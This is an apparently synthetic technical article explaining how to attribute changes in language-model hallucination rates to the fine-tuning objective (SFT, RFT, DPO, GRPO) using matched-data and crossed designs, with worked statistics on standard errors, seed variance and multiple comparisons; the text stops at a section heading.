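# Matched-data experiments for attributing hallucination changes to the training algorithm

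## Fine-tuning methods, hallucination and the problem of attribution

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further, on far fewer examples, to answer questions and follow instructions. Fine-tuning also changes how often the model hallucinates, or states something false as though it were fact. To investigate why, researchers run matched-data experiments, in which they train copies of the same model on the same examples using different methods and compare how often the resulting models get facts wrong.

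Matched-data experiments are needed because of how researchers usually report progress. For example, they may report that models trained with method A hallucinate less than models trained with method B, when the A models were trained for a thousand steps on one set of questions and the B models for three hundred steps on another. The difference could come from the method, the examples or the length of training.

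Real comparisons are even less controlled. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined five published methods for making models more factual and found no starting model or test set common to all five. For example, FLAME started from Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, while KnowRL started from two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. Scoring also differed. KnowRL's main measure excludes refused questions, while one measure for a third method, FAITH, gives credit for refusals.

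The same problem arises within a single training pipeline. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, first on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers and later with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, probably different from those in the examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then around 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Comparing the model before and after the last stage therefore means comparing two methods, two data sets and two amounts of training.

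### Hallucination on closed-book questions

A closed-book question must be answered from the model's memory, without documents or a search tool. A hallucination on such a question is a wrong answer. In everyday use, the word also covers invented citations or a false sentence in a long biography, but the narrow definition makes errors easy to count.

Amatya and colleagues label every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, or an abstention. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of all questions, including those the model declined. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right, gets 50 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If further training makes it also decline 20 of the 50 questions it got wrong, the rate drops to 30%, although the model still recalls the same 40 facts.

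An experiment starts from a base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under study. This can be a model that already follows instructions, although Lambert reserves the term for a raw text predictor. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and try each on a development set, a batch of questions kept out of training, to decide which copy to keep. They use a second batch, the test set, only for the final score. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, also removed any test question that asked for a fact already present in the training questions, so that memorising the training set could not raise the score.

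### Four training objectives

An objective is the quantity that training optimises, together with the rule for updating the model. In the notation used here, $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a target answer for every question. With $\mathcal{D}$ as the set of question-answer pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ as their number, it minimises

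$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The loss shrinks as the target becomes more probable. Developers usually apply it to the words of the answer but not the question. The formula has no term for the other answers the model might have produced.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) keeps this loss but takes its targets from the model's own answers. The model samples several answers to each question, a checker discards the bad ones, and SFT runs on the rest. In the general form that Lambert describes, the checker is a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. For factual questions, the checker can be a judge that compares each sample with the true answer. Yang and colleagues draw five samples per question and pick one correct sample at random as the target. If none of the five is correct, they drop the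 question for that round. They train for one epoch, sample again from the updated model, and repeat for up to 15 rounds. Because the training answers come from the current version of the model, the method is on-policy, or nearly so.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ to the same question. It also needs a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far the probability of an answer has risen since training began. The loss for one pair is then

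$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that governs how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one. The gradient makes the mechanics plainer:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\,\nabla_\theta\, g(y_c) - \nabla_\theta\, g(y_r)\,\big].$$

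The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the rejected answer is well ahead of the preferred one, and it approaches 0 as the preferred answer takes a large lead. Only the gap between the two matters so, as Lambert points out, both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

Yang and colleagues build their preference pairs from the question set. For each question, the preferred answer is the true one, and the rejected answer is the base model's most frequent mistake in 16 samples.

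Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a reward $r(x,y)$, a score for whatever answer the model produces. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the general goal as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

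The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from the starting model's, so it keeps training close to that model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) pursues this goal by comparing answers with one another. For each question the model produces a group of $n$ sampled answers, known as rollouts, and each rollout receives an advantage:

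$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, compares each rollout's reward with the value predicted by a second trained network, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average reward. Yang and colleagues use groups of five, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

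| Method | What training needs for each question | What becomes more likely | What becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | a target answer | the target | nothing in particular |
| RFT | a way to check sampled answers | a correct sample | nothing in particular |
| DPO | a preferred and a rejected answer | the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one | the rejected answer, relative to the preferred one |
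| GRPO | a reward for sampled answers | samples that beat the group's average | samples that fall below it |

### One question the model cannot answer

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, label a question Known if the model sometimes answers it correctly when tested, and Unknown if it never does. For example, they asked Google's PaLM 2-S model "Where is Benedict located?", for which the answer in their data set is Hubbard County. When the model always chose the most likely next word, its answers included Louisiana and New Mexico, depending on the examples in the prompt. With some randomness, they included Washington and Texas. The model never answered Hubbard County, so they labelled the question Unknown.

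Suppose this question is in the training set for all four methods. SFT raises the probability of "Hubbard County". The loss is computed the same way whether or not anything in the model's memory connects Benedict to that county. After enough repetitions, the model will output the correct answer to this question.

In Yang and colleagues' recipe, DPO trains on "Hubbard County" as the preferred answer and the model's most common mistake, say "Louisiana", as the rejected one. DPO therefore gives the model the true fact, as SFT does, but also pushes it away from one particular error. This may make both answers less likely, "Louisiana" much more so, and another wrong answer, such as "Texas", could gain the lost probability.

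Under RFT, the model samples five answers, the judge rejects all five, and the question drops out of the round. The model learns nothing about Benedict, but it also gets no practice in giving answers it has no basis for.

GRPO produces nearly the same result through a different mechanism. If all five rollouts are wrong, each receives a reward of 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward therefore contributes no gradient, and only the KL penalty can change the model. GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong answer only when another answer in the group received a higher reward.

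A model can sometimes answer a question correctly even when its most likely answers are wrong. When PaLM 2-S was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its most likely answers were "film director" and "actor", but random sampling also produced the correct answer, "journalist". If one rollout in five is "journalist", the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. RFT would keep "journalist" as its target. All four methods train the model towards the correct answer here, although RFT and GRPO do so only in rounds where at least one sample is correct.

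A different reward can also change what GRPO teaches about Benedict, so two experiments that both report "GRPO" can teach opposite habits. KnowRL uses GRPO with a reward that includes a correctness score of +2 for a right answer, +1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If that score were the whole reward, and four rollouts named the wrong place while a fifth said "I don't know", the refusal would have an advantage of +2 and training would make refusals more common. Under the 0-or-1 reward, the same refusal gets 0, as "Louisiana" does.

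### The conjecture about unknown facts

SFT and DPO train a model on facts it does not know, while RFT and GRPO mostly skip them. According to an old conjecture, training on such facts teaches the model to make facts up.

The earliest of three influential versions is Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate human demonstrations, which is what SFT does. Gao's concern is a demonstrator who knows more than the model. The human acts on some fact $h$ that the model cannot see, and to imitate the human's output $x$ the model has to average over what $h$ might be:

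$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this distribution amounts to guessing a value of $h$ and then treating the guess as an observation. The model copies the confidence of a human who had the fact, without having the fact itself. Conversely, a model that has more knowledge than its demonstrator will learn to act as though it had less. Gao argues that reinforcement learning should help, because a model earns the most reward when its confidence matches its knowledge. Gao adds that rewards can be gamed, and that the usual KL penalty penalizes a useful correction to the model's confidence as much as any other change.

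Schulman (2023), an OpenAI co-founder, brought the idea to a wide audience in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured the model as containing a graph of facts from its original training, with fine-tuning teaching it to read answers off that graph. If the graph already contains "Star Wars is science fiction", an example asking for the film's genre teaches the model to report that fact. But if examples ask for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph does not contain "Solo", they teach the model to answer when it lacks the fact, even though the target answer is true. Schulman expected the same harm when a small model trains on the answers of a larger one, which knows more.

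Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument in writing the same month and divided it into cases. If the model has already learned the answer, SFT strengthens the link between question and memory. If it has not, it may memorise the pair, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may learn to produce a plausible answer to any question. People writing the examples cannot avoid this last case, because they cannot tell which answers the model has learned. Goldberg concluded that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, since invented answers are mostly wrong and will score badly over time. The Benedict example shows a gap in this conclusion, at least for GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward, because when every rollout is invented, none scores badly relative to the rest. Goldberg concedes a related difficulty, that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce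 "I don't know" if the model never produces it.

A reader, KastanDay, raised a different objection in the comments on Goldberg's post. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so it could add the missing fact to the graph, much as the original training did, and the model's answer would then reflect stored knowledge. The conjecture therefore depends on whether the model acquires the fact or the habit from such examples, which argument alone cannot settle.

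All three writers present the problem as one of supervised imitation, but the mechanism they describe requires target answers that the model does not know. SFT on facts the model does know supplies none, so their accounts do not imply that SFT in itself causes hallucination or that reinforcement learning cures it. RFT minimises the same loss as SFT. If an RFT model hallucinates less than an SFT model, the loss cannot be the reason, but the filter that removed questions like the one about Benedict could be. The risk is also not limited to SFT, since Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may add new knowledge too.

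Suppose one team runs SFT on 10,000 questions, 4,000 of them beyond the base model's knowledge, and trains long enough for the model to learn even those, which models tend to learn late. Another team runs GRPO on 10,000 questions, 500 of them beyond the base model's knowledge, and reports a lower hallucination rate. If the conjecture is right, the second team could also have seen a lower rate than the first if it had used SFT.

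## The effect of the objective, defined and calculated

The two teams' models differ in both objective and data, so the gap between their hallucination rates doesn't show the effect of either one alone. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers have to specify which two models to compare and rule out every other explanation for the difference in their hallucination rates.

Let $H(o,d)$ be the hallucination rate that results from training a given base model with objective $o$ on data mix $d$, where a data mix is a set of training examples with a certain share of Unknown questions. Everything else stays fixed: the base model, the parameters that training may change, the test questions, the prompt and the rule for marking an answer wrong. The effect of the objective on mix $d$ is then

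$$\Delta(d) = H(\text{SFT},d) - H(\text{RL},d).$$

A positive $H$ means that the SFT model hallucinates more than the reinforcement learning (RL) model. The same definition works for any two objectives. $H$ is the estimand, the quantity that the experiment sets out to measure. It is an average over all the test questions researchers might have drawn and all the random seeds they might have used in training, so one trained model and one test set give only an estimate of it.

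An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, define effects on factual accuracy in a similar way, but they vary the prompt rather than the model. Each question has a potential outcome under every combination of conditions, and the effect of a condition is the average difference between outcomes with and without it. Researchers can copy a language model, so they can observe the outcome for the same test question both after SFT and after RL, whereas in medicine they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

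Because $d$ appears in the definition, the objective has a single effect only if $\Delta(d)$ is the same for every mix.

### Five premises

Suppose the SFT arm hallucinates more than the RL arm. Attributing the difference to the objective requires five premises:

1. Both arms start from the same base model.
2. Both arms train on the same data.
3. Training stops at comparable points.
4. Each arm has adequately tuned settings.
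5. The difference is larger than the noise.

If the base models differ, the model that knew more at the start will tend to get fewer questions wrong under either objective. The data mix can also differ, because whether a question is Unknown depends on the model. The same 10,000 examples could be 10% Unknown for one model and 30% Unknown for another. A less obvious mismatch occurs when RL starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, as it did for InstructGPT, because the experiment then compares one stage of training with two.

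If the training data differ, the data may cause what looks like an effect of the objective. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on the same problems, with one correct solution to each, did worse than RL, but RL had sampled eight solutions per problem. When SFT was given as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, it nearly matched RL, and adding 98,000 incorrect solutions closed the remaining gap. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes a similar deficit on decision-making tasks largely to SFT data that used the same fixed prompts throughout. In both papers, better-matched data removed a gap that researchers had credited to RL. Neither paper is about factual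 recall, so we don't yet know how much of a hallucination gap the data would explain.

If the stopping points differ, an arm may hallucinate less only because it has not yet learned its Unknown examples.

Tuning matters because a bad learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update, can by itself make one method score below another. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using either full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points on one of their models. They then tried six rates for each method, chose each method's best rate on separate validation data and repeated the test. LoRA then led by 0.37 points,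 and the two methods were equivalent within the 2-point margin the team had set in advance.

Giving both arms the same learning rate does not solve the problem. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (Zhu, 2026) compared two ways of training a small model to imitate a larger one. The gap between them was 10.1 points at one rate and 5.1 points at half that rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that several variants of LoRA reach similar peak performance once each is trained at its own tuned rate, though these rates can differ tenfold.

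A fair comparison gives each objective the same tuning effort, though the resulting settings may differ. The estimand then changes slightly, to the difference between two objectives that each run at well-chosen settings. Each objective must also be tuned on every data mix. A learning rate chosen for SFT on mostly Known examples could be too high when half the examples are Unknown, and the extra errors would then look like damage from the unknown facts.

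If any of the first four premises is false, the difference between the arms may be real but have another cause. If the fifth is false, there may be no real difference.

### Crossing objectives with data mixes

In a crossed design, researchers train every objective on every data mix. The smallest version has two objectives and two mixes, which makes four cells. The hallucination rates in this example are invented:

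| | 10% Unknown | 50% Unknown | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| RL | 18% | 19% | 1 point |
| Effect of the objective | 2 points | 9 points | Interaction: 7 points |

Comparing the SFT model from the 50% mix with the RL model from the 10% mix would suggest that RL reduces hallucination by 10 points. The opposite pair, SFT at 10% and RL at 50%, would suggest a reduction of 1 point. The matched comparisons, made within a column, show reductions of 2 points on the mix with few Unknown examples and 9 points on the mix with many.

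How much of the 10-point gap is due to the data? To get from 28% to 18%, both the data and the objective have to change. Changing the data first gives

$$28 - 18 = (28 - 20) + (20 - 18) = 8 + 2,$$

so the data account for 8 points and the objective for 2. Changing the objective first gives

$$28 - 18 = (28 - 19) + (19 - 18) = 9 + 1,$$

and now the objective accounts for 9 points and the data for 1. Both calculations are correct. One can average them, which assigns 5.5 points to the objective and 4.5 to the data, but 5.5 is a convention that describes neither mix. Without the other two cells, even these splits are unavailable.

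The two answers disagree because the objective has a different effect on each mix. The interaction measures how different:

$$I = \Delta(50\%) - \Delta(10\%) = 9 - 2 = 7.$$

Subtracting the effects of the data gives the same number, $8 - 1 = 7$. If the interaction were zero, the order of the changes would not matter. The interaction was close to zero in Alderete and colleagues' experiment, which crossed the two fine-tuning methods with two model architectures, an encoder and a decoder. The best and worst of the four combinations were 6.61 points apart. Changing the fine-tuning method first attributes 2.75 points to the method and 3.86 to the architecture. Changing the architecture first attributes 2.06 to the method and 4.55 to the architecture. The interaction is only 0.69 points, so either order supports the conclusion that architecture mattered more.

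For hallucination, the interaction is also the most direct test of the old conjecture about unknown facts. If the conjecture is right, SFT's disadvantage should grow with the share of Unknown examples, as it does in the invented figures. If SFT were 5 points worse on both mixes, the objective would still have an effect, but the share of unknown facts would not explain it.

An interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the error rates on the two mixes were 10% and 40% for SFT, and 5% and 20% for RL. The interaction would be 15 percentage points, even though RL would halve the error rate on both mixes. An and colleagues measure interactions in log-odds, using logistic regression. In the main example, the odds of a wrong answer are 1.14 times as high under SFT as under RL on the 10% mix, and 1.66 times as high on the 50% mix, so the interaction has the same direction in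 log-odds as in percentage points. Percentage points are easier to interpret. Whichever scale researchers use, they should choose it before they see the results.

### How precise 1,000 questions are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions. A model's score would have been a little different with another sample, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ questions,

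$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 questions and a hallucination rate near 25%, this is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points for one cell.

When each cell has its own 1,000 questions, the cells' sampling errors are independent, so their variances add. A difference between two cells has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.37$, or about 1.9 points. The interaction uses all four cells, so its standard error is $\sqrt{4} \times 1.37$, or about 2.7 points.

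A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. The interval runs from −1.8 to 5.8 points for the 2-point effect on the 10% mix, and from 5.2 to 12.8 points for the 9-point effect on the 50% mix. The interval for the interaction runs from 1.6 to 12.4 points, which excludes zero but is too wide to estimate the interaction's size precisely.

This last calculation is necessary because a significant effect on the 50% mix and a non-significant one on the 10% mix do not show that the objective matters only on the 50% mix. A significant and a non-significant result can be close together. Zhu made the mistake of relying on such a comparison in an earlier version of the learning-rate study. With three to five training runs per cell, one method changed by 6.23 points between two learning rates ($p = 0.032$) and the other by 2.63 points ($p = 0.25$). The interaction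 was 3.60 points with a standard error of 2.84, well within the range of chance. Zhu then made 12 runs per cell and found a significant interaction of 3.79 points with a standard error of 1.69.

A non-significant result is also not evidence that the objective has no effect. The interval from −1.8 to 5.8 is compatible with SFT being slightly better than RL or much worse. To conclude that two objectives are equivalent, researchers should fix a margin in advance, such as 2 points either way, and require the whole 90% interval to lie within it, as Alderete and colleagues did.

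### Pairing by question

All four models can answer the same 1,000 questions, and some questions are hard for all of them. Comparing the models question by question removes much of this shared difficulty. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' results across questions, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

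On the 50% mix, the SFT model gets 280 questions wrong and the RL model 190. Suppose that both models get 150 of the same questions wrong. Then 130 questions are missed only by the SFT model and 40 only by the RL model, and only these 170 questions contribute to the difference of 90, or 9 points. The paired standard error is about 1.3 points. It would be 1.9 if calculated from the two totals alone.

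The correlation in this case is about 0.55. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. The formula gives the same result when the correlation is 0.5.

For the interaction, researchers can score each model 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and calculate for every question $i$

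$$c_i = (Y_i^{\text{SFT},50} - Y_i^{\text{RL},50}) - (Y_i^{\text{SFT},10} - Y_i^{\text{RL},10}).$$

The average of $c_i$ is the interaction, and its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error. If every pair of models has a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces this standard error from 2.7 to 1.9 points.

Miller also gives a formula for planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With 1,000 questions and rates near 25%, the requirements are as follows:

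| Quantity | SE, separate questions | SE, same questions ($\rho = 0.5$) | Detectable effect, separate | Detectable effect, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two cells | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Interaction | 2.7 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

Using paired rather than separate questions therefore raises the chance of detecting the 7-point interaction from below 80% to above 80%. Neither design has enough questions to detect the 2-point effect on the 10% mix, which would take about 3,700 even with pairing.

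Sampling several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable when a model's answers vary randomly. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

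These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignores the grouping. A closed-book test that asks for the birthplace, employer and spouse of the same person could have the same problem. Treating all the questions about one person as a cluster when calculating the standard error would correct for this.

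### Variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns four particular trained models, but the estimand concerns the objectives used to train them. Training again with the same objective and data but a different random seed gives a different model, because the seed typically sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Even a perfectly precise test could therefore show that two models differ without showing that the difference comes from their objectives.

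Adding test questions cannot remove this error, because a seed can shift the answers to many questions at once. The usual formulas assume that errors on different questions are independent. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found that significant differences were more frequent than chance predicts on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, and less frequent on another test, HellaSwag.

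The spread between seeds varies greatly from one training recipe to another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and this 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured from single runs. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs of plain SFT and 1.6 points over four runs of a more elaborate recipe. *SD-Search* (2026), a study of models that use a search engine, reports that an SFT method varied slightly less over five seeds than two RL methods did. An experiment may therefore need more runs for one objective than for another.

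Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, the standard deviation for plain SFT on TriviaQA, estimated at 0.1 points, could really be about 0.7.

If the standard deviation between seeds is $\tau$ and each cell has $m$ training runs, the variance of the interaction is roughly

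$$\text{SE}_I^2 \approx \frac{4\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c_i)}{n}.$$

If $\tau = 1.6$ points in every cell of the invented example, the standard error of the interaction with one run per cell rises from 1.9 to about 3.7 points, and the interval around 7 includes zero. With five runs per cell, the standard error falls to about 2.4 and the interval runs from about 2.3 to 11.7. At one run per cell, seeds contribute more error than questions do, so adding four runs per cell reduces the standard error more than adding a thousand questions would.

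Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, calculates how many runs each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, counting only the error from seeds. At a standard deviation of 5 points, each arm needs 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2. At a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same formula gives about 10 runs for a 2-point difference. Verma warns that the formula requires the standard deviation between independent runs, and that the fluctuation between checkpoints of a single run cannot replace it.

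Few teams can do 99 runs, so some use a simpler threshold. For example, *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO and RFT and required a difference of more than twice the standard deviation between seeds.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Four objectives form six pairs, and on three data mixes that makes 18 comparisons. If no objective had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. (Comparisons that share a model are not independent, so the true figure would be somewhat different.)

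The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 18 would need a $p$-value below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) recommends Holm's procedure, which is less strict. Holm's procedure sorts the $p$-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%, and neither requires the comparisons to be independent.

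The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but corrects for all 36 possible pairs. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs roughly doubles the number of questions needed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer questions because it only limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

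*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) objects to such corrections because they make the verdict on two methods depend on which other methods are in the study. Adding a few irrelevant arms could make a real difference between SFT and RL statistically nonsignificant, and dropping some could make it significant again. The objection is sound, but it applies mainly when researchers can choose the set of comparisons after seeing the results. They can prevent this by naming a single primary comparison before training starts, as Alderete and colleagues did. In the invented example, the natural choice is the 7-point interaction, which needs no correction if it is the only primary test. The remaining comparisons can then be treated as secondary and corrected for their number.

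## Comparisons that fix the model or the benchmark but not the data

Training every objective on every data mix takes many runs, so researchers often use comparisons that need fewer. Some retrain several published methods on one base model and score them on one benchmark, but let each method keep its own data. Others train nothing and compare models that developers have already released. In both cases, the methods differ in their data as well as their objectives, so the difference between two methods' scores is not $\Delta(d)$, the effect of the objective on a single data mix, even though a results table with one row per method can look like a matched-data ablation.

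### Five factuality methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues retrained five methods for making models more factual, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions.

Two of the methods are offline, meaning they train on answers collected beforehand. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by factual accuracy or helpfulness. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but needs only single answers labelled good or bad.

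The other three methods are on-policy. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with the reward for refusals described earlier. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of GRPO that rewards true and relevant claims. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO. *FAITH* (2026) uses PPO and adds to each prompt an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

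| Method | Supervised training data | Later objective |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | human answers and answers sampled from Llama-2-70B | DPO |
| FactAlign | none beyond what the base model had already seen | KTO |
| KnowRL | examples of step-by-step reasoning | GRPO |
| FactGRPO | about 3,000 long answers with reasoning | GRPO variant |
| FAITH | short reference answers from question-answering sets | PPO |

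Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method in its original setup, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME improved biography scores by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of standard training 37.7% of the time instead of 51.2%. FAITH's PPO stage raised precision by 0.33 points instead of 1.20. KnowRL's released model matched its published gain in accuracy on attempted questions, but it declined to answer 93% of 500 questions and got only two right, compared with nine for its starting model. FactGRPO raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points instead of 21.2, but this run used only about a ninth of the published training steps.

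The common comparison used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. It also used 495 requests for biographies and 253 instructions from Alpaca-Fact, which also call for long factual answers. No method was significantly more accurate than the base model on the short questions. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the base model.

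VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, splits each long answer into claims and searches the web for evidence supporting them. If it finds support for $S$ of $T$ claims, precision is $S/T$. Recall is $\min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is a target number of claims, set at 20 for biographies, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Only two gains over the base model were significant, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had a precision of 37.2%, compared with the base model's 28.3%, but its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims and its F1 was 3.6%, compared with the base model's 32.5%. FactGRPO had an F1 of 34.2%, a gain of 1.7 points that is no longer significant if $K$ is 23.

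The result also depends on the evidence used for fact-checking. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, FactGRPO's precision went from slightly below the base model's to significantly above it.

### Before and after the alignment step

Amatya and colleagues also tested each model after its supervised stage alone, before the later objective, which they call the alignment step. Subtracting correct and declined answers from their totals gives the hallucination rate at each point:

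| Method | SimpleQA, supervised stage | SimpleQA, full method | TruthfulQA, supervised stage | TruthfulQA, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 15.4% | – | 47.6% |
| FLAME | 11.1% | 11.7% | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| FactAlign | – | 15.5% | – | 45.4% |
| KnowRL | 14.0% | 14.6% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| FactGRPO | 53.0% | 53.4% | 39.9% | 40.1% |
| FAITH | 95.3% | 95.1% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The base model declines to answer 81% of SimpleQA questions. FactGRPO's model declines 41% and FAITH's declines none, so both give far more wrong answers than the base model, even though their accuracy is slightly higher. Nearly all of the increase in wrong answers had appeared before reinforcement learning began. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's model has a lower rate of wrong answers than the base model, but it also declines more often and gets fewer questions right.

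The alignment step changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than 3 points. None of these changes was significant. Amatya and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage already sets the format and length of answers, which leaves the alignment step little to change. FAITH fits this explanation, since the average length of its biographies falls from 274 words to 3 in the supervised stage and stays at 3 after PPO.

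FAITH's supervised stage trains the model to answer every question, including those it could not already answer correctly, so it also carries the risk described in the conjecture about unknown facts. However, training only on short answers, with no refusals, could teach a model to stop declining even if it could already answer every training question correctly. Nobody can separate these two explanations without sorting the training questions by whether the base model could already answer them.

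The alignment step may also have had a small effect because it received little training. Over FactGRPO's 400 steps, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, while the rewards for individual batches varied by up to 0.9. Because the average reward barely rose, this run doesn't show how longer training would affect hallucination.

### Changing the data under a fixed objective

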